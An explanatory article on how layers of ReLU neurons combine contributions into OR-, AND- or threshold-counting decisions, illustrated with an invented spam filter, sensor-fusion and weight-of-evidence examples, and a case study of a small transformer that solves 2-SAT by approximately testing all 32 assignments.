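# Redundant neurons and OR-like decisions in trained classifiers

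## How does a layer of neurons produce a yes-or-no answer?

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from examples. These networks contain many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. To produce a yes-or-no answer, a network often multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Sometimes one neuron's weighted output is large enough to exceed the threshold by itself. The layer of neurons then behaves much like the logical operation OR, which is true if at least one of its inputs is true. At other times no single weighted output is large enough, and the total exceeds the threshold only when several neurons that respond to the same inputs contribute to it.

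The difference matters to researchers who study how trained networks work, though not to someone who only wants correct answers. Many of these researchers would like to describe a network in terms of true and false, but a weighted sum is neither. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in a small network they trained on a logic problem.

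### Three neurons and one score

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, and perhaps the most common, is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

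Take an invented spam filter that counts two things in a message: links, and words in capital letters. It has three neurons, and each applies ReLU to its own sum:

- Neuron A computes links − 1.
- Neuron B computes ½ × links + ½ × capitalised words − 1.
- Neuron C computes capitalised words − 2 × links.

A message with two links and two capitalised words gives A and B an activation of 1 each. C's sum is 2 − 4 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

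Suppose the filter turns the three activations into one answer in two steps. It first computes two intermediate numbers, u = A + 2B and v = A + 2C. It then computes a score, 2u + v − 6, and answers "spam" if the score is above zero. For this message, u is 3 and v is 1, so the score is 6 + 1 − 6 = 1, and the filter answers "spam".

Substituting u and v into the second step gives 2(A + 2B) + (A + 2C) − 6, which is 3A + 4B + 2C − 6. Each neuron's output coefficient is the amount that one unit of its activation adds to the score, once all the later linear steps have been multiplied together. A neuron's contribution is its activation times its output coefficient. Here A contributes 3, B contributes 4 and C contributes 0. The total is 7, so the filter outputs yes because 7 exceeds the threshold of 6.

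The same substitution works for any number of linear steps, meaning steps that only multiply by fixed weights and add constants. Jurafsky and Martin write two such steps as W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the list of inputs, the Ws are tables of weights and the bs are biases. This multiplies out to W₂W₁x + W₂b₁ + b₂, which is again one table of weights (W₂W₁) and one bias (W₂b₁ + b₂). They use this to show that a network needs nonlinear functions, because without them a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The same algebra makes a trained network easier to read, since everything after the last ReLU collapses into one coefficient per neuron.

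The collapse can't include the ReLU. If the spam filter had no ReLU, C would keep its value of −2 and contribute −4, the total would fall from 7 to 3, and the answer would change to no. No fixed set of weights on links and capitals can reproduce the combined effect of the three neurons, so the neurons are the natural place to look for how the network reaches its answer. The steps after them are mostly simple arithmetic.

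The raw score is called the logit. Many classifiers compute a separate logit for each possible answer and then apply softmax, a function that converts the logits into probabilities adding up to 1. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the answer with the largest logit also gets the highest probability. With two answers, subtracting one logit from the other again gives a single score to compare with a threshold. A neuron's output coefficient for that score is the difference between its coefficients for the two answers.

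Three messages show how differently the same filter can arrive at its total.

| Message | Activations of A, B, C | Contributions of A, B, C | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links, 2 capitalised words | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 4, 0 | 7 | spam |
| 4 links, no capitalised words | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 4, 0 | 13 | spam |
| 2 links, 1 capitalised word | 1, 0.5, 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 5 | not spam |

For the first message, neither A nor B would have been enough alone. For the second, A passes the threshold of 6 on its own.

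### AND, OR and NOT as sums

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a model of the neuron that one could describe in propositional logic, the logic of statements that are either true or false. This logic mainly uses three operations. "P AND Q" is true only if both statements are true. "P OR Q" is true if at least one of them is, including when both are. "NOT P" is true when P is false.

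If true is 1 and false is 0, each logical operation becomes a sum with a threshold. OR adds the two inputs and answers yes if the sum exceeds 0. AND adds the same inputs with the same weights and answers yes if the sum exceeds 1. *Building Logic from Neurons*, a chapter of a university course, uses thresholds of 1 and 2 because its sums only have to reach the threshold, but the two conventions agree when the inputs are 0 or 1. NOT gives its input P a weight of −1, adds a bias of 1, and answers yes if the result, 1 − P, exceeds 0. Because AND and OR use the same weights, one has to know a neuron's threshold to tell which of the two it computes.

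A weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute some simple functions. One is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Jurafsky and Martin credit this 1969 result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. With threshold t and weights w₁ and w₂, two false inputs give a sum of 0 and must give no, so t is at least 0. One true input must give yes, so w₁ and w₂ each exceed t. Since t is at least 0, w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, and two true inputs give yes when XOR requires no.

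The textbook's solution to the problem uses a layer of two ReLU neurons. The first computes P + Q, the second computes P + Q − 1, and the output is the first activation minus twice the second. With one true input, the activations are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. With two, they are 2 and 1, so the output is 0. The second neuron lowers the score because its output coefficient is negative. In the spam filter, all three coefficients are positive, so no neuron can cancel what another adds, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

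Sums match logic in these examples because the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a ReLU neuron's activation can be any number from zero up, such as 0.5 or 3.

### Where the sum sits in a transformer

Palumbo and colleagues' network is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the standard version in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Only a few of its parts matter here.

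A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position, and a series of blocks updates these vectors. Each block has two main components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions by computing a weighted sum over the current position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the tokens. The MLP layer then works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by a table of weights, applying ReLU, and multiplying by a second table. The neurons are in the middle of the MLP layer, and their activations are the outputs of ReLU.

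Attention and the MLP layer each add their output to the vector they receive, through a residual connection. Attention's output therefore travels by two routes, one through the MLP layer and one around it. After the last block, a table of weights called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into logits, one for each token that could come next. To use the model as a classifier, we let two tokens stand for the two answers and read their logits at the last position.

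As in the spam filter, the score for "yes" is a sum, r + c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …, where each a is the activation of a neuron in the last MLP layer, each c is that neuron's output coefficient, and r is whatever reaches the score without passing through those neurons, chiefly along the residual route. The answer is yes when the neurons' contributions add up to more than −r. This threshold was 6 for every message in the spam filter, but here it can vary between inputs because r can. We need to measure how much it varies in each network before saying that a certain activation is "enough".

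A second complication is that the standard design applies layer normalisation just before the unembedding. This step divides the vector by its standard deviation, so a unit of activation adds more to the score on some inputs than on others. Palumbo and colleagues merge the MLP layer's second table with the unembedding, and both of these steps are linear with fixed coefficients.

### Neurons that overlap

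Two or more neurons are redundant when they respond to the same inputs and push towards the same answer. In the spam filter, neurons A and B are redundant because both respond to links and push towards "spam". A redundant neuron can still be necessary. Without B, the filter would get the first message in the table wrong, because A's contribution of 3 falls short of 6, but it would still get the second one right.

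Some researchers use "redundant" more strictly. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey by Räuker and colleagues, uses it for neurons that one can remove by reworking the weights, and classes them as "frivolous", meaning unimportant to the network. For instance, if B's activation were always exactly twice A's, one could delete B and raise A's coefficient from 3 to 11 without changing any answer. This doesn't work for neurons that overlap only in part. Their case is more interesting because the answer may depend on having both neurons on some inputs but not on others.

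The definition of redundancy requires both the shared inputs and the shared push. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures redundancy by concept alone. The method represents what each neuron responds to as a vector, measures each neuron's similarity to its closest match in the set, and averages the results. The paper warns that neurons can score as similar and still do different jobs: one may respond to a zebra's stripes and another to those of a striped fish, and a network must use them for opposite purposes to tell the two animals apart.

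Redundancy, in which several neurons do the same job, is also easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A layer can easily have both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a polysemantic neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and suggests that such sharing may be an efficient way to store many features in few neurons.

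*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that were most active on each class of a dataset, and found that for film reviews more than 60% of them were the same for both classes. The paper treats this overlap as a high degree of polysemanticity, but it could have a simpler explanation, because neurons that are strongly active on almost any English text would also be counted. Determining which answer a neuron supports requires its output coefficient as well as its activity.

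### Describing the layer in true and false

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. They hope this work will let people predict how a network behaves on new inputs, and monitor and control AI systems better.

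This work can produce a discrete interpretation, which describes each neuron or step in the network as true or false instead of as a number. People find "this neuron is true when the message has several links" easier to reason about than a column of decimals. Palumbo and colleagues also have a technical reason for using discrete values. They accept a description only if both its intermediate results and its final answers equal the network's own on nearly all inputs, and testing for equality is workable only with discrete values. In a second network, which adds numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113, they compared values at an intermediate step after rounding to one decimal place, and the test failed completely. Logical descriptions also allow the use of automated solvers, programs that can check a statement for every possible case, while experiments check only some.

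Such a description needs a cut-off above which a neuron counts as true, and choosing one can be awkward, as the spam filter shows. If a neuron counts as true whenever it is active at all, the three messages in the table get the same description (A true, B true, C false), yet the filter lets the third one through. A cut-off of 0.75 separates the third message from the first two but still gives those two the same description, even though A alone would be enough to pass the threshold for the second message and not for the first. With a cut-off of 2, the activation above which A passes the threshold by itself, every neuron is false for the first message, but the filter still classifies it as spam.

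We can't draw conclusions about trained networks from an example with three invented neurons. In a trained network, the coefficients may be so large, or the activations so clearly high or low, that the choice of cut-off hardly matters. For a real layer, we have to find out whether one neuron determines the answer or many contribute to it, and whether a Boolean description can express that difference.

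## When does a weighted sum behave like a logical OR?

A weighted sum behaves like an OR when each active neuron contributes more than the threshold and no other neuron can lower the total. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the contributions of n neurons on some input, and let T be the threshold. The answer is yes when s₁ + … + sₙ > T. If none of the contributions is negative, the total is at least as large as any one of them, so a single contribution above T is enough for a yes.

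This fails once some coefficients are negative. With T = 6, a contribution of 7 is enough by itself, but a second neuron that contributes −3 lowers the total to 4 and changes the answer to no. A neuron can then force a yes only if its contribution exceeds T plus the most that the other neurons could subtract. That amount may be hard to bound because ReLU activations have no upper limit. The signs of the coefficients are therefore the first thing to check. In the network that Palumbo and colleagues studied, all the coefficients large enough to matter are positive.

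### Neurons that are either on or off

Suppose each of the n neurons is either off and contributes 0, or on and contributes the same positive amount s. With m neurons on, the total is ms, so only the number of active neurons matters. Let k be the smallest whole number for which ks exceeds the threshold T. The answer is yes when at least k of the n neurons are on, which is a counting rule (also called an M-of-N rule). The rule is an OR when k = 1, meaning that s alone exceeds T. It is an AND when k = n, meaning that all n neurons together exceed T but n − 1 do not. If ns does not exceed T, the answer is always no.

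*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) is about sensors that vote on whether an event has occurred, and it describes this as the most general voting rule. Three small cases with T = 6 show the range of behavior.

| Contributions when on | Total with one on | Total with two on | Total with three on | k | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
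| 7 and 7 | 7 (yes) | 14 (yes) | | 1 | OR: either suffices |
| 4 and 4 | 4 (no) | 8 (yes) | | 2 | AND: both are needed |
| 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 (no) | 7 (yes) | 10.5 (yes) | 2 | any two suffice |

The three neurons at 3.5 act as neither an OR nor an AND. No single neuron is sufficient, and none is necessary, because the other two can reach the required total.

A sum with unequal weights can combine these patterns. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an article by Alessio Ragno about a network layer that can be read directly as logic, gives an example with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5. The input with weight 5 exceeds the threshold alone, but the two inputs with weight 2 exceed it only together, so the rule is "x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)". Because Ragno's layer has only positive weights, switching an input on can never change a yes into a no.

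The same two neurons can produce both the 7-and-7 case and the 4-and-4 case. Suppose two ReLU neurons each have an output coefficient of 2. On an input that gives both an activation of 3.5, they contribute 7 each. Either contribution alone would reach the threshold, so the pair acts as an OR. On an input that gives both an activation of 2, they contribute 4 each. The weights and threshold haven't changed, but now both neurons are needed to reach the threshold, so the pair acts as an AND.

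So one can't classify a layer as an OR or an AND from its weights alone, unless its activations take only two values. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses ablation to sort connections inside language models into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add up. By the arithmetic above, a sum with a threshold could act as a different type of gate on different inputs.

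### Graded activations

When activations are graded, comparing the weighted sum with OR requires defining when a neuron is "on". The natural choice is to count a neuron as on when its contribution exceeds T. A logical OR then outputs "no" only if every contribution is T or less.

We can treat the contributions as the coordinates of a point. For two neurons, the "no" region of the true OR is a square with side T, and for n neurons it is an n-dimensional box. The sum gives "no" only where the coordinates add up to T or less. With two neurons, this region is a triangle that fills half of the square. With three, it is a tetrahedron that fills one sixth of the cube. In n dimensions, it is a simplex that fills 1/n! of the box, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n.

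The factor n! comes from counting orders. Replacing the contributions with their running totals, s₁, s₁ + s₂, and so on up to the full sum, leaves volumes unchanged. It turns the simplex into the set of points whose coordinates lie between 0 and T and never decrease from one to the next. Since n different numbers can appear in n! orders, and each order takes up an equal share of the box, the increasing order takes up 1/n! of it.

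For three neurons, in five sixths of the box, no single contribution exceeds T but the total does. For example, if T = 6 and the contributions are 3, 2 and 2, a true OR gives no, but the sum gives yes because the contributions add up to 7. The share rises to 23/24 for four neurons and to all but about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

These shares would be frequencies only if the activations filled the box evenly, which real activations do not. With T = 6, contributions spread evenly between 0 and 6 would average 3 each, so ten neurons would total 30 on average and the classifier would output yes for almost every input. ReLU also outputs exactly zero for many inputs, and only the active neurons count in the comparison. If two neurons out of ten are active, the relevant shapes are the triangle and the square, and the share is one half. The geometry shows how much room there is for joint decisions,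 and finding out how often they occur requires measurements on a trained network.

However the activations are distributed, a total above T requires at least one contribution above T/n, because n contributions of T/n or less cannot add up to more than T. For three neurons and T = 6, every yes therefore requires some contribution above 2, and any contribution above 6 guarantees a yes. If no contribution ever falls between 2 and 6, the sum and the true OR agree on every input. For a layer of graded neurons to be an OR in this strict sense, activations must be clearly low or clearly high. This condition becomes harder to meet as neurons are added. With thirty neurons and T still at 6, a contribution must be at most 0.2 to count as clearly low.

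### The shape of the "no" region

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The box and the simplex are both convex. When the output coefficients are positive, the "no" region is also convex in the space of the layer's input vectors.

As the layer's input moves along a straight line, a ReLU neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate. Its activation therefore stays at zero, follows a straight slope, or does one on each side of a single bend. The graph can only bend upwards, so the activation halfway between two inputs is never more than the average of the activations at those inputs. A sum of activations with positive coefficients has the same property. If that total is T or less at both inputs, it is also T or less at the midpoint, and the same argument works for every other point between them.

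*Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) extends the argument to networks of any depth, provided that all the weights applied to earlier neurons are non-negative. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) describes how designers enforce this condition during training. Ordinary classifiers are trained without it, so one has to check the signs of the trained weights. A residual connection around the layer doesn't affect the argument, because it adds only a linear term.

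Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) prove a converse for a single layer in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*. If the total is convex, no "isolated" neuron can have a negative output coefficient. A neuron is isolated if, at some input, it switches on or off and no other neuron does. Only the isolated neuron changes the slope of the total at that input, so a negative coefficient would bend the total downwards.

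A negative output coefficient can make the "no" region non-convex. The textbook network for exclusive or has one such coefficient. Its output is 0 when P and Q are both 0 or both 1, but it is 1 at the midpoint, P = Q = ½, so a "yes" input lies directly between two "no" inputs.

Another network, ReLU(P − Q) + ReLU(Q − P), gives the same four answers with positive output coefficients. Its "no" region is the line P = Q, which is convex. One neuron responds when only P is true and the other when only Q is true, and the output is an OR of the two. A layer with positive output coefficients can therefore compute exclusive or. But each neuron in such a layer can only raise the output, so the answer is "no" when the neurons' total contribution is too small.

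Convexity doesn't distinguish a layer that acts as an OR from one that acts as a sum, because the "no" region is convex in both cases. It also applies only to the vectors that enter the layer. Earlier layers may not preserve straight lines in the original input, so we can't conclude anything about mixtures of two messages or two formulas.

A network can compute a true OR of graded quantities with another ReLU. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), and comparing the larger number with T gives the square "no" region instead of the triangle. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (2018) shows that ReLU networks with non-negative weights between layers can compute the maximum of several linear functions exactly. If only linear steps follow the neurons, however, the network adds their contributions instead of taking the largest.

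### Adding up evidence

Whether one neuron should be able to force the answer depends on how reliably it indicates that answer. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the statement is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the statement is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

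The statistician I. J. Good popularised the logarithm of this factor as the "weight of evidence". According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), Good showed that it is the only measure that adds across independent observations and is consistent with the likelihood principle, a standard rule of statistical inference.

In a classifier that ends in softmax, the difference between two answers' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. Adding 6 to that difference multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 400.

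Alan Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a code-breaking paper from the Second World War that editors typeset after its release, contains an example with both kinds of cue. The question is whether a certain man died of heart failure. Turing measures evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, and uses made-up statistics. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. Three facts then count in favour:

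- The man died in bed (4.3 decibans).
- His father died of heart failure (3.8).
- His bedroom was on the ground floor (10).

Heart failure is more likely than not when the evidence exceeds 6. The bedroom is enough alone. Neither of the other two facts is enough alone, but together they add up to 8.1. All three add up to 18.1, which makes the odds about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

At the extreme, a cue that never occurs when the answer is no has infinite weight, and *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) explains that the probability of yes is 1 when that cue is present. An OR suits such cues because once one is present, the others can't change the answer. When every cue is weak, a sum is better, because an OR would either ignore most of the evidence or act on too little of it.

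Engineers face the same problem when they combine reports from many sensors. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chair–Varshney rule, which is optimal when the sensors report only yes or no, their error rates are known, and their reports are independent given whether the event is real. Let d be the probability that a sensor reports yes when the event is real, and f the probability that it reports yes when there is no event. A yes report adds ln(d/f) to the score. A no report adds ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)), which is negative if d is larger than f. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015), a paper on detecting radio pulses, points out that this is a weighted counting rule.

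A layer of on-off neurons can compute the same rule, even though an inactive ReLU neuron contributes zero rather than a negative amount. To get the same result, we raise the threshold by the total that the sensors would subtract if none of them responded, and add each sensor's share of that total to its contribution when it responds. Two hypothetical groups of three identical sensors, starting from even odds, give very different results.

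| Sensors | d | f | Threshold | Contribution of a yes report | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 10% | 6.6 | 4.4 | at least two of three |
| Specialised | 30% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 6.1 | OR |

The specialised sensors miss most real events, so silence from one is only weak evidence that nothing happened. But they give so few false alarms that a single report is close to conclusive. General sensors respond to nearly every real event, so if only one of the three reports yes, the silence of the other two outweighs it.

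Both calculations assume independence, and redundant neurons are not independent. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the general formula, in which a second cue adds only the weight it still has once the first is known. Suppose two neurons always respond together, each is worth 4 alone, and T = 6. The pair is still worth only 4, so the answer should be no, but adding the two weights gives 8, and so a yes.

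Training adjusts all the coefficients together, so it can correct for the overlap, for instance by giving each neuron a contribution of 2. A neuron's contribution in a trained layer therefore needn't match the weight of its evidence taken alone. Turing faced a similar problem with letters in a cipher, and judged that treating them as independent was "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation".

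### How false alarms accumulate

An OR becomes riskier as the number of neurons grows. *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (2015) points out that when the true answer is no, one wrong sensor report makes an OR wrong, but when it is yes, the OR is wrong only if every report is wrong.

If n independent detectors each give a false alarm with probability f, the probability that none does is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the OR gives a false yes with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table compares the OR with rules that require two or three detectors to agree, for f = 1%.

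| Detectors | False yes if one is enough | If two must agree | If three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 34 | 28.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 7.9% |

Palumbo and colleagues' network has 34 neurons that matter. If an OR combines 34 detectors that each give a false alarm on 1% of inputs, the overall false alarm rate is nearly 29%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector could give a false alarm only about once in 3,400 inputs. Requiring at least two detectors to fire lowers the overall rate from nearly 29% to 4.5% with the same detectors.

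A rule that requires more detectors to respond misses more real events. If each of three independent detectors responds to half of the real events, an OR catches 87.5% of them, a two-of-three rule catches 50%, and an AND catches 12.5%.

Overlap changes these figures too. If all 34 detectors were exact copies, they would give false alarms on the same inputs, and the overall false-alarm rate would stay at 1% under every rule. If the neurons overlap only partly, the rate should fall between 1% and the earlier figures, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

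Requiring agreement also works only if at least two neurons respond to every kind of input that should get a yes. In a layer of specialists with no overlap, each neuron must be able to produce a yes by itself, so each must almost never respond by mistake. With enough overlap, each neuron can contribute less, so that one mistaken response can't change the answer.

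## What did a transformer trained on satisfiability learn?

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether logical formulas can be true and worked out how it does so. They published this case study at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They conclude that the network tries more or less every way of making the formula true and combines the results in a step that resembles an OR.

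### The 2-SAT problem

A 2-satisfiability (2-SAT) formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins two literals with OR, and a literal is either a variable, such as x₁, or its negation, NOT x₁. An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. The problem is to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists.

The formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂) has two clauses and two variables, so there are four assignments to try.

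| Assignment (x₁, x₂) | x₁ OR x₂ | NOT x₁ OR x₂ | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT | true | true | true |
| TF | true | false | false |
| FT | true | true | true |
| FF | false | true | false |

The formula is satisfiable, because TT and FT both work. Each clause rules out one combination of its two variables, the one that makes both literals false. Adding the clause (x₁ OR NOT x₂) would rule out FT, and adding (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂) would rule out TT. With all four clauses, no combination is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

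Trying every assignment becomes slow as formulas grow, since each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. A program can solve 2-SAT much faster by following implications from literal to literal. For example, the clause (x₁ OR x₂) means that if either variable is false, the other must be true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true leads to the conclusion that it is false, and vice versa.

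In the four-clause formula, for example, if x₁ is true, the second clause makes x₂ true, and then the fourth makes x₁ false. If x₁ is false, the first clause makes x₂ true, and then the third makes x₁ true. This method's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

A network trained on 2-SAT could learn to follow implications, to try assignments, or to use a statistical shortcut that is right most of the time. High accuracy alone doesn't show which of these it learned.

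### The data and the network

Palumbo and colleagues collected a million satisfiable formulas and a million unsatisfiable ones, each with ten clauses and up to five variables, and trained a transformer on 60% of them. Because the two groups are the same size, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. The transformer was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

The network could not have reached this accuracy by memorising the training formulas. With five variables, there are 40 clauses that join two different variables, ignoring the order of the literals. There are about 8 billion formulas of ten such clauses, even if we also ignore the order of the clauses, and the network trained on 1.2 million.

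The network has two blocks, with 512 neurons in the MLP layer, and its two possible answers are "satisfiable" (SAT) and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT).

The first block works as a parser, combining the symbols of each clause so that the second block receives information about whole clauses instead of separate literals. The grouping matters because the same literals can give different results when paired differently. Suppose x₁ is true and the other variables are false. Then (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₁ OR NOT x₄) is false, because its first clause is false. Swapping x₁ and x₃ gives (x₂ OR x₁) AND (x₃ OR NOT x₄), which is true.

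### From the neurons to the answer

The decision happens in the second block and is easiest to trace backwards from the logits. The SAT and UNSAT logits are negatives of each other, so the network outputs SAT exactly when the SAT logit is above zero.

The SAT logit includes the contributions of the neurons in the second MLP layer and the direct effect of the second block's attention. Palumbo and colleagues found that the attention's effect always lowers the SAT logit by less than 6. The neurons' threshold therefore varies from formula to formula but is always between 0 and 6.

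The network therefore answers UNSAT unless its neurons raise the score. This default suits the problem because one satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, while proving that it is unsatisfiable requires ruling out every possible assignment.

Only 35 of the 512 neurons have a non-negligible output coefficient, and 34 of those, the evaluating neurons, matter to the answer. Their coefficients are all positive and above 2.9, so none of them can cancel what another adds.

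### How one neuron can test an assignment

A single ReLU neuron can check whether one particular assignment satisfies a formula. Its weighted sum starts from a positive constant, and each clause that the assignment makes false subtracts enough to make the sum negative. The neuron is therefore active exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

The assignment TFFFF makes x₁ true and the other four variables false. Five literals are then false: NOT x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅. A clause is false under TFFFF only if both its literals are on this list, as in (NOT x₁ OR x₂) or (x₃ OR x₅). Ten of the 40 possible clauses meet this condition. A neuron that tests TFFFF must have a large negative response to those ten and no response to the other 30.

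Here is how such a neuron would behave with an invented constant of 3, an invented penalty of 5 per false clause, and an output coefficient of 2.9.

| Clauses that TFFFF makes false | Weighted sum | Activation | Contribution to the SAT logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 8.7 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −7 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron needs information about all ten clauses at once, which attention in the second block can bring to the last position. In the simplest arrangement, attention gives every clause the same weight, so the last position receives the average of the ten clause vectors. Every formula has ten clauses, so each vector is always scaled by a tenth, and the neuron's weights can be ten times larger to compensate. A false clause has the same effect on the neuron wherever it appears in the formula.

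Because the penalty of 5 is larger than the constant of 3, a single false clause is enough to silence the neuron. If the penalty were 2, an assignment that failed on one clause would leave a sum of 3 − 2 = 1, and the neuron would still add 2.9 to the SAT logit. Such near misses are common. In a random formula whose clauses each join two different variables, an assignment makes any given clause false with probability ¼, so it makes exactly one of ten clauses false with probability 10 × ¼ × (¾)⁹, or about 19%. On average, then, about six of the 32 assignments fail by just one clause. With one such neuron for each assignment, six near misses would add about 17 to the SAT logit, and the network would classify many unsatisfiable formulas as SAT.

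In logical terms, the neuron computes an AND over ten clauses, each of which is an OR of two literals.

### Trying all 32 assignments

Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 assignments, so a layer can hold a test for every one of them. The network as a whole then carries out roughly this procedure:

1. Read the formula and identify its ten clauses.
2. For each of the 32 assignments, check whether it makes any clause false.
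3. Answer SAT if at least one assignment makes no clause false, and UNSAT otherwise.

In the slides for their conference talk, Palumbo and colleagues describe the network as a simple parser followed by "approximate brute-force evaluation", where "brute force" means trying every possibility. The network runs all its checks at the same time, and one layer of neurons is enough for any number of them. The faster method of following implications must be done one step at a time, which may be harder to fit into two blocks.

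The word "approximate" is needed partly because some evaluating neurons test more than one assignment, according to the list that Palumbo and colleagues give. A neuron of the kind described above can test one assignment exactly, but it can't always do so for two.

An example shows why, using the assignments TFFFF and TFFFT, which differ only in x₅, and a neuron that should be active when either satisfies the formula. The four formulas in the example share eight clauses, all true under both assignments, and differ in the last two.

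| Formula | Last two clauses | Satisfied by TFFFF? | Satisfied by TFFFT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (x₂ OR x₅), (x₃ OR x₅) | no | yes |
| Q | (x₂ OR NOT x₅), (x₃ OR NOT x₅) | yes | no |
| R | (x₂ OR x₅), (x₃ OR NOT x₅) | no | no |
| S | (x₃ OR x₅), (x₂ OR NOT x₅) | no | no |

The neuron should be active for P and Q and inactive for R and S. But P and Q together contain the same clauses as R and S together. If each clause changes the neuron's weighted sum by a fixed amount, the sums for P and Q add up to the same number as the sums for R and S. The sums for P and Q must both be positive, so the sum for R or S must also be positive, and the neuron is active for a formula that neither assignment satisfies.

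Such a mistake may not change the final answer, because a third assignment may satisfy the formula. Still, it means that "this neuron tests TFFFF and TFFFT" can be a good but inexact description of a neuron.

### The claim of an OR

Step 3 of the procedure is a logical OR over assignments, which the network has to compute by adding contributions. Palumbo and colleagues argue that the sum works as an OR because any one evaluating neuron can make the output SAT once its activation is above about 2.

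Attention lowers the SAT logit by less than 6, and each unit of activation raises it by at least 2.9. An activation of 6 ÷ 2.9, or about 2.07, in any one of the 34 neurons is therefore enough to offset attention's effect on any formula. Many cases need less; if attention lowers the logit by only 3, an activation just above 1 is enough. The other evaluating neurons can't undo the result, and the remaining neurons in the layer could do so only if their negligible coefficients added up to a substantial effect.

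An OR gives the same answer whether one or several of its inputs are true, which is useful here because satisfiable formulas often have more than one satisfying assignment. In a random formula like those described above, each assignment has a (¾)¹⁰ chance, about 5.6%, of satisfying all ten clauses, so a formula has 1.8 satisfying assignments on average. Unsatisfiable formulas have none, so the average among satisfiable formulas is higher. A formula that leaves out one of the five variables always has an even number of satisfying assignments, because changing the missing variable doesn't affect any clause.

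The bounds establish that one strongly active neuron is sufficient for SAT, but not that one is necessary. Three neurons with activations of 0.7 would each contribute at least 2.03, for a total of at least 6.09, which also exceeds the threshold on every formula. The last step is an OR in the full sense only if satisfiable formulas usually push some neuron above 2, which depends on the activations that real formulas produce.

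The network correctly answers UNSAT only if nearly all of these evaluating neurons have activations at or very close to zero. If all 34 had an activation of just 0.07, together they would contribute at least 6.9, and the network would wrongly answer SAT. The large penalties for false clauses keep the activations low enough by making the sums negative.

### A problem small enough to enumerate

The evidence comes from one small network trained on one task, which Palumbo and colleagues call "a simple logic task" in their summary for general readers. Another network trained on the same formulas might divide the assignments among its neurons differently, or might not use brute force at all.

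The task is also unusual in having few enough possible assignments for a single layer to cover them all. Ten variables would give 1,024 assignments, twice the number of neurons in the layer, and 25 would give over 33 million. The small number helped the researchers too, because they could compare each neuron with a complete list of assignments.

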